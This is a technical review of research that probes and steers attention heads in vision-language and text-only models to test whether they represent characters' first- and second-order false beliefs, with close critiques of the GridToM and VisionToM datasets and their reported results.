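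Majumdar and colleagues calculated these four accuracies for the models' answers. When the protagonist was the first lever-holder, Qwen2-VL and Gemma-4 both scored 100%, 0%, 100% and 100%, which is the pattern of a model that reports whether the event happened. InternVL2.5 came close, with 84%, 0%, 95% and 100%. LLaVA-NeXT-Video also scored 100% and 0% when the event happened, but it scored near chance when the event did not happen.

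They do not give the same breakdown for the probes. It would be easy to produce because the training and validation data already include the counter scenarios, and it would show directly whether a probe detects the event, the layout or their combination.

### Not seeing and believing falsely

Even a probe that passed all these tests on Relay Chain would only have detected whether the protagonist saw something. Psychologists consider judging whether a person can see an object (Level 1 perspective taking) simpler than attributing beliefs, and they distinguish it from judging how the object looks to that person (Level 2).

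*Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (Prunty, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested both levels with pictures of a person in a room with a letter or number on the floor, viewed from above like the scenes in GridToM and Relay Chain. In pilot tests the models often failed to work out which way the person was facing, so the researchers added an arrow. Asked whether the person could see the symbol, GPT-4o was right 67 to 78% of the time, depending on the person's orientation, and o4-mini 81 to 99%. Level 2 questions, which asked which symbol the person saw (for example, a 6 or a 9), were harder. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 82% when the person shared the viewer's perspective to 7% when the person faced the opposite way. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the study did not probe their activations. The results do show that a VLM can get even Level 1 judgements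 wrong, so a probe that detects visibility from frames alone would be a real finding, although it would not be a probe for belief.

A false belief requires both a blocked view and an earlier belief that has gone out of date. If the yellow agent closed its door before the white agent entered any room, it would have missed everything but would have no reason to believe that the white agent was in the red room. Adding such ignorance scenes to GridToM would show whether a probe detects missed events or beliefs. A probe for missed events would classify these scenes like FB scenes, while a belief probe should classify neither statement as believed.

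Text-only stories offer another way to separate belief from visibility. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* compares beliefs that follow from what a character saw with beliefs that the text states. When the model had to infer the belief, changing which of two painters the character saw changed its answer in about 99% of cases. When the text stated the belief, adding a sentence about what the character saw left 95 to 100% of answers unchanged. Researchers could therefore test a probe by stating the belief outright and varying the visibility sentence. The probe's output would change with that sentence if it detected visibility, but would match the stated belief if it detected belief.

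### False beliefs, old photographs and copied lists

Psychologists use false photographs as a control for false-belief tests because a photograph can be out of date without involving a belief. For example, a photograph of a food truck becomes outdated when the truck drives away. In people, a brain region called the right temporoparietal junction responds much more to false beliefs than to photographs, maps or signs that no longer match the world. Sahin and colleagues looked for a similar specialisation in text-only models and mostly found the opposite.

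In one story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives off. Bob then moves the truck to Juniper Lane, and the question is where Alice would go to find it. In the photograph version, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before or after the move, and the question is where the picture shows it. The code version uses a Python list, `a`, and has no characters who could see a change, miss it or hold a belief about it. The command `b = a.copy()` creates a separate list that keeps its old values when `a` changes, while `b = a` only gives the same list a second name. The program then changes one entry of `a`, and the question is what the same entry of `b` contains.

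The key comparison uses two stories with the same answer. In one, Alice misses the truck's move from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane. In the other, she watches it move from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue. The right answer is Elm Avenue both times, but only in the first story is her belief out of date. The researchers ran the model on the first story and replaced the output of one head at the final token with its output on the second. A head that carries only the answer should have no effect, because the answers are the same. A head that carries the information that Alice's belief is up to date should push the model towards the truck's current location, Juniper Lane. For each head they calculated

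$$\text{score} = (f'_{\text{Juniper}} - f'_{\text{Elm}}) - (f_{\text{Juniper}} - f_{\text{Elm}})$$

where f is the model's raw score (its logit) for a possible next word, and f′ is the same score after the replacement.

In Qwen2.5-14B, which has 48 layers of 40 heads, the heads with a strong effect were concentrated in layers 29 to 35. Sahin and colleagues call them divergence heads because they respond to a difference between a representation and the current state of the world. Another set of story pairs changed the answer but not whether the belief was out of date. The strongest heads for these pairs, which retrieve the answer, were in layers 36 to 46. Across all 1,920 heads, the scores from the two sets of pairs correlated at only 0.21.

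A third set of pairs changed both things at once. The sum of the first two scores had a correlation of 0.98 with the new scores, compared with 0.81 and 0.72 for the two scores separately. Gemma-2-27B showed the same order of layers and an equally close fit. The model seems to compute whether the belief is out of date, then use the result to retrieve the old or the current location.

The divergence scores for photographs and code correlated at 0.85 with each other, about as strongly as each did with the scores for beliefs, but a head could still use a different signal in each task. To test this, the researchers selected 22 divergence heads from the belief task. For each head and task they calculated the average difference between its outputs on outdated and up-to-date prompts, and added this direction to the head's output in the other tasks. The table gives the effect on the model's answer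 as a percentage of the effect of the task's own direction:

| Test prompts | Belief direction | Photograph direction | Code direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photographs | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

On belief prompts, the direction derived from photographs worked slightly better than the one derived from beliefs. Assigning the same directions to the wrong heads had almost no effect. The transfer was much weaker for code, so part of the signal may be specific to each task.

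In every story, the outdated answer is the location mentioned first, so a head that encoded "choose the first location" would look just like a divergence head. The Python programs correct this flaw by varying the position of the relevant entry separately. The similarity between the heads' outputs on different programs had a correlation of 0.85 with the distinction between a copy and a second name, but only 0.10 to 0.21 with three measures of position. When the researchers held the position of the answer constant, replacing the heads' outputs still changed the answer about as much as before. In a further experiment, however, position was a better match than divergence, so the signal may still contain some positional information.

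Sahin and colleagues also showed how the signal guides retrieval. They took the average difference between false-belief and true-belief prompts in the residual stream after layer 41 and added four times this difference to true-belief prompts. The retrieval heads in layers 42 to 46 then attended more to the old location than to the current one, and accuracy fell from 92.9% to 64.4%. Subtracting the difference from false-belief prompts moved attention the other way, but accuracy fell only slightly, from 96.9% to 94.2%. The signal influences where the heads attend but evidently does not determine the answer alone.

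The divergence heads carry s, which in the label algebra is the condition (true belief or false belief). A linear TB–FB probe would very likely find these heads, but its accuracy would not show whether the signal concerns minds.

### Where a model separates belief from reality

Sahin and colleagues asked the same question about Alice's belief each time and varied whether the belief was out of date. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* instead keeps the story fixed and varies the question. For example, a prompt says that Anna believes a cup is blue and that in reality it is red. The model then completes "Anna thinks the cup is", "In fact the cup is" or "The cup is".

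The researchers searched for a small set of directions in the activations that controls the answer. They tested whether copying only that part of the activations from a prompt with another colour made the model answer with that colour. In three model families, directions trained to change the answer about Anna's belief were on average 87 to 95% as effective at changing the answer about the real cup. The model appears to store both colours in the same format, with nothing in these directions to mark one as a belief. The researchers call this store the value slot.

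The distinction appears at the end of the question instead. The researchers took another small set of directions from a prompt about a different object and a different colour, and copied it into the final token. In every case, the model switched from the cup's real colour to the colour Anna believed it to be, or the reverse, and never gave the colour from the other prompt. The copied part, which they call a router, must therefore have selected between belief and reality without containing a colour. Belief and reality have separate routers, and in the main experiments neither had more than 20% of the other's effect. When the researchers removed the belief router from OLMo-2-7B during normal processing, its accuracy on questions about belief fell from 96% to zero.

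In one of their controls, a linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B could tell at the colour word whether the colour belonged to the belief or to reality, with 100% accuracy in layers 1 to 28. The cue is easy to find, since the words "believes" or "in reality" come shortly before the colour. Yet the directions that control the answer at that word do not differ between belief and reality, so a probe can separate the two perfectly at a point where the model does not use the difference to choose its answer.

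The models completed the bare sentence "The cup is" with the real colour 75 to 100% of the time. The statements used to probe BigToM and first-order GridToM scenes are also bare, such as "The white agent is now in the purple room". This may partly explain why the omniscient label is much easier to predict than the protagonist label in text-only models. Repeating the probing with "The yellow agent believes that" in front of each statement would test this.

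### Belief or any mismatch

Sahin and colleagues found no machinery specific to beliefs in the heads they identified, but they do not conclude that language models have none. They point out that other circuits could exist, and that their short, regular stories might allow the model to rely on a template. They tested only first-order beliefs, in two models.

No comparable experiment exists for VLMs, but GridToM could be adapted for one. A camera could take the yellow agent's place and photograph the scene before or after the white agent moves to the purple room. If a TB–FB probe trained on scenes with the yellow agent also worked on scenes with the camera, it would be detecting a general mismatch between a representation and the world. A failure would be harder to interpret, because scenes with a camera look different.

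Probes for the protagonist label face the same problem. A photograph can show the white agent in the red room just as the yellow agent can believe it is there, so the labels in the two kinds of scene follow the same formula. The most informative scenes would contain both a photograph and an agent with a belief. Suppose the yellow agent sees the white agent move to the purple room, but the camera took its picture before the move, so the agent's belief is true and the photograph is out of date. A probe that tracks the agent's belief should classify the statement about the purple room as true, while one that responds to any outdated representation should wrongly follow the photograph. Sahin and colleagues suggest a similar test with two people, Alice and Bob, who have different information about the same object.

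## Probing second-order beliefs

GridToM appears to be the only video dataset on which researchers have trained probes for second-order beliefs. In its scenes, what the yellow agent believes can differ from what the white agent thinks the yellow agent believes. However, a model that overlooked a single event could answer every second-order question correctly without representing a belief about a belief.

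### A door that changes after the white agent looks

The second-order scenes begin like the first-order ones. The yellow agent watches the white agent enter the red room, then goes into the green room and either closes the door or leaves it open. Unlike in the first-order scenes, the white agent sees whether the green door is open as it moves from the red room to the purple one. The question is which room the white agent thinks the yellow agent believes the white agent is in.

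In TB scenes, the green door stays as the white agent saw it, so the white agent is right about what the yellow agent can see. In FB scenes, the yellow agent opens or closes the door just as the white agent looks, too late for it to notice. Suppose the white agent sees a closed door, and the yellow agent then opens it and sees the white agent leaving. The white agent wrongly thinks that it moved unobserved. The story in which Sally watches through the keyhole and an example in Buckingham et al. (2024) have the same structure. GridToM also includes the reverse, in which the white agent sees an open door, and the yellow agent then closes it and misses the move.

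| Green door when the white agent looks | Green door afterwards | The white agent is really in | The yellow agent believes it is in | The white agent thinks the yellow agent believes it is in | Second-order condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| open | open | purple | purple | purple | TB |
| closed | closed | purple | red | red | TB |
| closed | open | purple | purple | red | FB |
| open | closed | purple | red | purple | FB |

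The last two rows depend on the white agent not looking at the green door again, although it still has to walk to the purple room. People seem to accept this, since they answered 99.8% of the FB questions correctly with video and captions.

The videos may not show the door changing. Li and colleagues describe the second-order tasks as the first-order ones with "minor narrative adjustments", and the versions with an open door and a closed door already account for all 1,296 videos. If the change appears only in the captions, the frames of an FB scene show the door staying as the white agent saw it, and only the text reveals what the yellow agent really believes.

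### What the four scenes separate

The first-order and second-order beliefs vary independently. Whether the yellow agent believes "purple" or "red", the white agent attributes "purple" to it in one scene and "red" in another. A probe that detects only the yellow agent's belief would therefore be right about the white agent's belief in every TB scene and wrong in every FB scene.

Reality does not vary in the same way. The colours change from map to map, but the white agent always ends up in the second of the two rooms it enters. If the four scenes are equally common, some simple strategies would score as follows:

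| Strategy | TB | FB |
|---|---|---|
| Name the room the white agent is really in | 50% | 50% |
| Name the room it entered first | 50% | 50% |
| Name the room the yellow agent believes it is in | 100% | 0% |
| Overlook the last change of the door, then name the room the yellow agent would believe it is in | 100% | 100% |
| Work out what the white agent thinks the yellow agent believes | 100% | 100% |

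The fourth strategy exposes the main weakness of the design. Without the change of door, each FB scene becomes one of the TB scenes, and the yellow agent's belief in that simpler scene is the right answer to the second-order question. A model with only first-order abilities would therefore do better if it missed the event that makes the scene second-order.

The labels show why. Let c be +1 if a statement names the white agent's real room and −1 if it names the earlier one. Let a be +1 if the green door is open when the white agent looks, and b be +1 if it is open afterwards, with −1 for a closed door in both cases. Then

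$$y_1 = b \cdot c, \qquad y_2 = a \cdot c$$

where $y_1$ is the first-order label (the yellow agent believes the statement) and $y_2$ is the second-order label (the white agent thinks the yellow agent believes it). The product $y_1 y_2 = a \cdot b$ is +1 in TB scenes and −1 in FB scenes, so the second-order condition depends only on whether the door changed.

As with the first-order labels, a linear probe on a head that encodes these facts separately can reach at most 75% accuracy. Higher accuracy on new scenes would be evidence that the model had combined the room in the statement with the door state at the moment of the look. But a model can use that door state, a, which predicts the right room perfectly, without treating it as something the white agent saw.

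The text-only study *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) raises a more general form of this problem. Questions with the same number of nested beliefs can differ in how many different events those beliefs depend on, and earlier research found that some deeply nested questions have shortcuts that skip part of the chain. GridToM's TB scenes allow such a shortcut, because the question can be answered from the yellow agent's belief without considering the white agent's view of it.

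### Statements and labels for the probes

In Li and colleagues' second-order design, a positive example and its negative counterpart share the same video and differ only in the statement. The design is cleaner in this respect than the first-order one, in which the videos differed for FB scenes.

The wording of the statements is more awkward. A typical one is that the yellow agent believes the white agent is now in the red room. It does not mention what the white agent believes, although the label depends on that. The statement labelled true correctly describes the yellow agent's belief in TB scenes but not in FB scenes.

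First-order statements also leave out whose view determines the label, but second-order statements name a different agent, and nothing in the input tells the model to evaluate them from the white agent's point of view. Low accuracy could simply mean that the model evaluated the statement as written. High accuracy in both conditions would be more interesting, because the model would have either encoded the white agent's view unprompted or overlooked the change of door.

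### Reversed answers in the printed examples

The paper prints one example of each of the four scenes, and in both TB examples the answer contradicts the caption. In one, the green door stays open and the white agent sees this, so the answer should be purple, but the printed answer is red. In the other, the door stays closed and the answer should be red, but the printed answer is purple. The statements marked as true and false are swapped in the same way. Both FB examples are consistent with their captions.

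The test itself probably used the right answers. If its TB answers had been reversed, people who understood the scenes would have scored close to zero, but they scored 99.9%.

The labels used for the probes are a separate matter, and an error there would be serious. In TB scenes, the correct second-order answer is the room the yellow agent believes in, so reversing it gives the other room. In FB scenes, the correct second-order answer is already the other room. With only the TB labels reversed, "true" would therefore always mark the statement that the yellow agent does *not* believe:

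| Green door: at the look, afterwards | The yellow agent believes | Correct second-order answer | Answer printed in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| open, open | purple | purple | red |
| closed, closed | red | red | purple |
| closed, open | purple | red | red |
| open, closed | red | purple | purple |

A probe trained on the printed labels would be a first-order probe with its output reversed, so its accuracy would provide no information about second-order beliefs. There is no evidence that this happened, and a mistake in preparing the figure would also explain the reversal. AnnaLeee's *GridToM* repository on the model-sharing site Hugging Face includes the dataset's annotation file, so other researchers can compare its TB answers with the captions before reusing the labels.

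### Accuracy maps and model answers

Li and colleagues also mapped second-order probe accuracy for all heads of LLaVA-NeXT-Video and Qwen2-VL, again without giving numbers or saying where the accurate heads are. Without the best heads' accuracies, we cannot compare them with the roughly 69% that chance alone could produce on a validation set of this size. Separate accuracies for TB and FB scenes would be even more useful, because a probe that had learned the yellow agent's belief would fail on the FB scenes.

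The second-order maps could also help to explain why some late heads are accurate in the first-order maps. Their accuracy may come from the difference between the two videos, which is absent in the second-order comparison. If heads in the last layers predict the second-order label equally well, that difference cannot fully explain their accuracy.

The models' answers, before any steering, were poor. These results from 2025 are for video and captions together:

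| | TB | FB | Both right | Exactly one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o | 50.0% | 47.3% | 5.3% | 86.7% |
| Doubao-1.5-vision-pro | 50.0% | 45.2% | 17.1% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL2-small | 56.9% | 46.8% | 7.0% | 89.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 48.7% | 39.8% | 0.2% | 88.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 64.3% | 37.8% | 15.4% | 71.3% |

The last column follows from the other three, by the same calculation as for first-order questions.

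Li and colleagues describe the VLMs as close to random guessing, which is true of the separate TB and FB scores. But random guessing would get both questions right in 25% of cases and exactly one right in 50%. GPT-4o got exactly one right in 86.7% of cases, so it was following some pattern. If the two questions in a set have opposite answers, always naming the same room would produce these scores. That would fit GPT-4o's first-order results with captions, where it almost always named the room the white agent had entered first.

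Removing the video helped some models, but less than Li and colleagues suggest when they write that language models excel at the text-only tasks. The best language model, Doubao-1.5-Pro-32k, made no errors on first-order questions but got both second-order questions right in only 50.9% of cases. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 84.4% on first-order questions to 41.4% on second-order ones. These models had the full captions, which state what each agent saw, so the difficulty is not only in reading the frames.

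Given only the video, people answered 81.0% of TB questions correctly but 99.8% of FB questions. If doubts about the view through an open doorway lowered the TB score, as in the first-order test, they should also have lowered accuracy in the FB scenes where the white agent sees an open door, but apparently they did not. This may be because most of the FB scenes in the human test had a closed door at the moment of the look. If the same were true of the probing data, the first room would nearly always be the right answer in FB scenes, and the four cases would not be balanced.

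### Evidence from text-only models

Unlike BigToM, ToMi contains second-order questions, but Zhu and colleagues do not report probing them, and everything they describe is first-order.

In the only printed example, Evelyn and Owen are in a cellar with a belt in a bathtub. Evelyn leaves, and Owen moves the belt to an envelope, so Evelyn would still look in the bathtub. A second-order question might be where Owen thinks Evelyn will look. The answer is again the bathtub, because Owen has no reason to think Evelyn knows about the move. Since the two answers match, this story could not distinguish a probe for what Evelyn believes from a probe for what Owen thinks Evelyn believes, even with a second-order label.

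*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* provides the closest text-only evidence. It tested whether the directions that control Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answer about a character's belief also control its answer about what one character thinks another believes. Directions trained on first-order beliefs moved the second-order answers across 90% of their range, and directions trained on second-order beliefs moved the first-order answers across their full range. The two sets of directions share a three-dimensional core.

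The model therefore seems to store the content of both kinds of belief in the same format. The routers, which select the perspective, did not transfer from first-order to second-order beliefs. If VLMs work similarly, a probe that detects only the content of a belief may be unable to distinguish the two orders, and researchers would have to look for the difference in whatever selects the perspective. This result comes from one text-only model, although the study reports a similar pattern across several architectures for other nested representations, such as a painting of a photograph.

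The accuracy of the model's second-order answers also depended heavily on the prompt format. It was close to chance when the model simply continued a text, but as high as the test could measure in a chat format. GridToM's probes read activations after a bare statement, so they may underestimate what a VLM can represent when asked about a second-order belief.

No other study appears to have probed second-order beliefs in VLMs. The labels used in VisionToM (Liu et al.) and Relay Chain each concern a single agent.

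### A design that isolates second-order content

A better dataset would vary four things independently: where the white agent is, where the yellow agent believes it is, where the white agent thinks the yellow agent believes it is, and whether the green door is open.

Varying the white agent's true location requires a return trip in some scenes. In half of the scenes, the white agent would go from the red room to the purple room and stay there, as it does now. In the other half, it would go to the purple room in full view of the yellow agent and then return to the red room. If the yellow agent missed the return, it would believe "purple" instead of "red".

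The door is harder to separate from the beliefs. As long as it determines what the yellow agent can see, the white agent attributes the correct room to the yellow agent whenever the door is open at the last look. The solution is to give the green room a window with a blind and put the yellow agent in a corner where it can see out only through the window. The blind then determines what the yellow agent can see, so the door can be open or closed at random.

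| Blind when the white agent starts its last move | Blind afterwards | One-way trip, really in purple: first-order belief / second-order belief | Return trip, really in red: first-order belief / second-order belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| up | up | purple / purple | red / red |
| down | down | red / red | purple / purple |
| down | up | purple / red | red / purple |
| up | down | red / purple | purple / red |

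The table covers all eight combinations of reality and the two beliefs. Each combination appears once with the door open and once with it closed, which gives 16 scenes per map.

The blind is also a cue, because nobody could infer the beliefs unless something visible determined them. Researchers could train a probe on scenes where the door controls the view and test it on scenes where the blind does. A probe that had only learned to combine "door open" with a room would fail the test.

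These scenes would still not expose a model that fails to encode the last change. The dataset also needs scenes in which the white agent looks back and sees the blind move. If the blind goes up in these scenes, the white agent knows that the yellow agent can see it, so a model that misses the change gives the wrong answer. Scoring a first-order probe on the scenes where the blind moves unnoticed would also help. If that probe decodes the yellow agent's belief correctly, the model has encoded the change.

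Each statement about the white agent's location would have three labels: whether it is correct, whether the yellow agent believes it (first-order), and whether the white agent thinks the yellow agent believes it (second-order). When the 16 scenes are equally common, a perfect probe for any one label scores 50% on the other two. Researchers could train a probe on the first-order label and score it on the second-order label. A score near 50% would show that the probe does not read the second-order belief. A separate probe trained on the second-order label would show whether that information is present.

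A further transfer test would name the perspectives in the text. Researchers would train a probe to tell whether statements such as "The yellow agent believes that the white agent is in the red room" are correct. They would then apply it, without retraining, to statements that begin "The white agent thinks that the yellow agent believes". In second-order FB scenes, the two versions of a statement have opposite labels, so the possible results are easy to tell apart:

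| Accuracy on the nested statements in FB scenes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| near 100% | the same direction marks correct belief statements of both orders |
| near 0% | the probe still responds to the yellow agent's actual belief |
| about 50% | the direction does not carry over to the nested statements |

Accuracy near 100% would be consistent with the shared format found in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but the probe might be detecting whether a statement is correct, even when the statement isn't about a belief. Applying the probe to plain statements about the colours of the rooms would test this.

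Accuracy near 50% on the nested statements could result from their wording alone. When Zhu and colleagues compared probe directions in Mistral-7B, the directions for different tasks within BigToM were more similar to each other than to those for ToMi, whose stories follow a different template. The nested statements therefore need first-order controls of similar length, such as "The video shows that the yellow agent believes that the white agent is in the red room". If the probe also fails on the controls, its failure on the nested statements is weak evidence that the heads do not encode second-order beliefs.

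## Whether the model uses what the probes read

Researchers test whether a model uses the belief information that probes detect by changing the outputs of attention heads as the model runs and checking whether its answers change. This technique, called steering, has clearly changed a text-only model's answers about beliefs. The evidence from VLMs is weaker, and steering has hardly affected the actions they choose.

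### Steering along a probe direction

The method comes from *Inference-Time Intervention*, the text-only study of truthfulness. Researchers rank the heads by probe accuracy and choose the top K. While the model answers a question, they add a vector to the output of each chosen head, just before the output projection:

$$z^{l,h} \leftarrow z^{l,h} + \alpha\,\sigma^{l,h}\,u^{l,h}$$

Here u is the probe direction, rescaled to length 1, and σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along that direction. Multiplying by σ makes the shift larger for heads whose outputs vary more. The researchers choose α, which sets the strength of the shift, and a negative α reverses its direction. The rest of the model then runs as usual.

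Suppose a head outputs only two numbers, (1, −2), the direction is (0.6, 0.8) and σ is 0.5. The output's position along the direction is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−2) = −1. With α = 4, the push has length 4 × 0.5 = 2, so it adds (1.2, 1.6) and moves the output to (2.2, −0.4), whose position is +1. If the probe's weights are twice the direction and its constant is zero, its probability for "true" rises from 0.12 to 0.88. The push necessarily raises the probe's probability, but it changes the model's answer only if later layers respond to the same direction.

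Majumdar and colleagues used α = 10 and α = −10, and Li and colleagues report that steering on GridToM works for values of α between roughly −50 and 50. A push of ten standard deviations moves a head's output far outside its normal range, so the answer might change because the push disrupts the model generally. The usual control is a push of the same size in a random direction. If that changes the answers just as much, the probe direction has no special role.

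### Better tracking or a shifted bias

Suppose later layers choose between "purple" and "red" by comparing a weighted sum of the head's numbers with a threshold. The added vector is the same for every scene, so it changes the sum by a fixed amount, which has the same effect as moving the threshold. The model then answers "purple" more often in both TB and FB scenes, so it becomes more accurate in one condition and less accurate in the other. The vector can improve accuracy in both conditions only if it changes how later layers respond to the scene.

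The first-order GridToM scores, with video and captions and no steering, show how strong such a bias can be:

| | TB | FB | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4o | 6.2% | 100% | 6.2% |
| Doubao-1.5-vision-pro | 16.8% | 100% | 16.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 26.6% | 97.0% | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek-VL2-small | 68.4% | 43.8% | 13.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 53.2% | 42.8% | 0.8% |

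GPT-4o almost always answers with the first room, so pushing it away from that answer could greatly raise its TB accuracy without improving its belief tracking. Language models can have the same bias. Given only the captions, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0% on TB and 100% on FB, although the captions were enough for Doubao-1.5-Pro-32k to make no first-order errors.

A simple calculation helps to tell tracking from bias. For matched pairs of scenes,

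$$\text{TB} + \text{FB} - 100\% = \text{both right} - \text{both wrong}$$

We can call this difference the net score. It is zero for a model that always gives the same answer to both scenes, and zero on average for one that guesses. GPT-4o's net score is 6.2%. A higher net score is better evidence of tracking than a higher score in one condition, but it can also rise when steering removes a strong bias that was hiding some sensitivity to the scene.

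### Text-only models

Zhu and colleagues steered the 16 best heads of the text-only Mistral-7B while it answered BigToM questions about what a character believes:

| Direction | TB | FB | Both right | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 95% | 33% | 31% | 28% |
| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% | 30% |
| Towards "the protagonist believes this" | 96% | 30% | 29% | 26% |
| Away from "this is correct" | 84% | 49% | 41% | 33% |
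| Joint: believed but incorrect | 85% | 66% | 58% | 51% |

Random directions did almost nothing, so the effect of the joint direction, which comes from the four-way probe, is not due to disruption alone.

Shifting activations along the direction of the ordinary protagonist probe did not change the model's answers either, even though that direction predicts the protagonist's belief well. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a stronger signal about reality may overpower this direction's effect.

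The joint direction also reduced Mistral-7B's bias towards the current state of affairs, which it named in about 60% of cases instead of 81%. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, can estimate how much of the improvement this explains. Suppose each story produces a noisy internal score for the current state, which is higher on average when the character saw the change, and the model names the current state if the score exceeds a threshold. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the model's sensitivity to what the character saw is

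$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{TB}) + \Phi^{-1}(\text{FB})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into the matching number of standard deviations. Sensitivity rose from 1.64 − 0.44 = 1.20 to 1.04 + 0.41 = 1.45. If only the threshold had moved, by enough to lower TB accuracy to 85%, FB accuracy would have risen from 33% to about 57%. The shifted bias could therefore account for some 24 of the 33 points gained. With about 100 stories per condition, the other nine could be sampling error. The calculation may be a little too harsh, since part of the drop in TB accuracy comes from invalid answers.

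Even if most of the gain comes from a shifted bias, steering along this direction changes the model's choice between belief and reality, while steering along random directions does not. Steering also had little effect on unrelated abilities. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, Mistral-7B scored 57.5% without steering and 57.7% with it.

The results for another text-only model, DeepSeek-7B, were less clear. The joint direction raised its FB accuracy from 47% to 74% but lowered its TB accuracy from 73% to 63%. The share of pairs with both answers right barely changed, from 37% to 38%, and random directions gave 40%. The share with both wrong fell from 17% to 1%, so the model reversed its answers less often, but it gave the same answer to both stories more often.

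### Steering on GridToM

Li and colleagues steered two VLMs along the protagonist probes' directions. With video and captions, LLaVA-NeXT-Video's first-order accuracy rose from 53.2% to 63.8% on true-belief scenes and from 42.8% to 51.6% on false-belief scenes. The share of pairs in which it got both scenes right rose from 0.8% to 22.0%. For Qwen2-VL, they report a rise from 26.6% to 60.4% on true-belief scenes, from 97.0% to 97.4% on false-belief scenes, and from 23.6% to 31.2% on both scenes in a pair.

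The three steered figures for Qwen2-VL cannot all be right. With 60.4% on TB and 97.4% on FB, the model must have got both right in at least 60.4 + 97.4 − 100 = 57.8% of pairs, but the reported figure is 31.2%. The table gives the TB gain as 33.8 points. If 33.8% was instead the steered TB accuracy, the numbers fit exactly: 33.8 + 97.4 − 100 = 31.2, with no pair entirely wrong, just as before steering. The TB gain would then be 7.2 points. This is only an inference, but it fits the researchers' remark that changing K and α within the working range affects performance by no more than 10% on average.

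The other results are consistent. The share with both wrong follows from the reported figures and includes invalid answers:

| Model and input | Both right, before → after | Both wrong, before → after | Net score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order: LLaVA-NeXT-Video, video and captions | 0.8% → 22.0% | 4.8% → 6.6% | −4.0% → 15.4% |
| First-order: LLaVA-NeXT-Video, video only | 0.4% → 16.4% | 1.4% → 10.8% | −1.0% → 5.6% |
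| First-order: Qwen2-VL, video only | 5.2% → 18.6% | 4.4% → 12.6% | 0.8% → 6.0% |
| Second-order: LLaVA-NeXT-Video, video and captions | 0.2% → 10.2% | 11.7% → 6.9% | −11.5% → 3.3% |
| Second-order: Qwen2-VL, video and captions | 15.4% → 24.2% | 13.3% → 2.5% | 2.1% → 21.7% |
| Second-order: LLaVA-NeXT-Video, video only | 0.3% → 12.3% | 9.0% → 14.2% | −8.7% → −1.9% |
| Second-order: Qwen2-VL, video only | 2.1% → 19.5% | 13.0% → 21.4% | −10.9% → −1.9% |

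The rise from 0.8% to 22.0% still leaves the result below the 25% that guessing would give. Steering could produce such a rise just by making a model's answers less uniform, but then the share with both wrong would rise just as much, and with captions it did not. LLaVA-NeXT-Video's first-order net score rose by 19.4 points and Qwen2-VL's second-order net score by 19.6, so less uniform answers alone do not explain these two improvements.

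The steering results without captions leave much less to explain. On second-order questions, both models still got slightly more pairs entirely wrong than entirely right after steering. Qwen2-VL's share of pairs with both answers right rose by 17.4 points, but it was still no better than guessing.

Li and colleagues report no control with random directions, but they found that steering along the omniscient probe's direction had a smaller effect than steering along the protagonist's. This suggests that the choice of direction matters but doesn't explain why. The first-order directions may also partly reflect the difference between the two videos in FB scenes.

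### Learned corrections in VisionToM

Liu and colleagues ran controls with random and reversed directions, but VisionToM uses its probes only to select the 64 heads to change, not to set the steering direction. The vector it adds to each head has two parts. The first is the average difference between the head's outputs for intact frames and for frames altered to mislead the model. The second comes from small neural networks. Liu and colleagues sorted each head's outputs for wrong answers into clusters and trained one network per cluster to turn those outputs into the output for the right answer. This second part depends on the input, so it can do more than shift a threshold.

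Accuracy on EgoToM's belief questions was as follows:

| Model | No steering | Random | Reversed | VisionToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 38.9% | 39.2% | 20.6% | 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.6% | 36.0% | 24.3% | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 43.6% | 43.6% | 35.5% | 59.8% |

Liu and colleagues report the best result they obtained with random directions, which makes this a demanding control. The evaluation covered about 235 belief questions, so the two smaller models gained about 15 correct answers each and the 72B model about 38. LLaVA-NeXT-Video also improved by 13.0 points on questions about goals and by 5.7 on questions about actions. Its whole gain on belief questions came from the trained networks, which reached 45.3% on their own. The correction for altered frames had almost no effect by itself (39.2%).

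These gains are unlikely to come from a preference for one of the four option letters, because the models also improved when they answered in their own words. The share of LLaVA-NeXT-Video's belief answers that were both correct and informative, as judged by two language models, rose from 19.2% to 30.8%.

It is less clear whether the corrections relate to beliefs. Like VisionToM's probes, the networks learned from right and wrong answers, so they may have learned only how well an answer fits the scene.

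Some evidence comes from a transfer test in which Liu and colleagues applied the corrections learned on EgoToM to MMToM-QA, again with video only. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on belief questions rose from 47.0% to 64.3%. But if the test used MMToM-QA's three types of belief question equally, a model that always answered that the person thinks the object is in the place the question names would score 67%, so the gain could come from a shift in bias toward that answer. Corrections trained on MMToM-QA itself reached 70.7%, only slightly above that 67%.

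### From beliefs to actions

In the experiments so far, researchers steer a model along a belief direction and then mostly ask it about beliefs. In *CARD*, Majumdar and colleagues steered along the probe direction for one of Relay Chain's three labels (belief, knowledge or intent) and asked about another. The question about intent is what the protagonist should do next. They steered at the last token and compared the answers for α = 10 and α = −10.

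The table gives the share of answers that differed between the two settings when they steered along the belief direction. It covers 144 cases in which the protagonist is the first lever-holder:

| Model | Belief question | Knowledge question | Action question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 15.3% | 29.2% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 33.3% | 29.9% | 4.9% |
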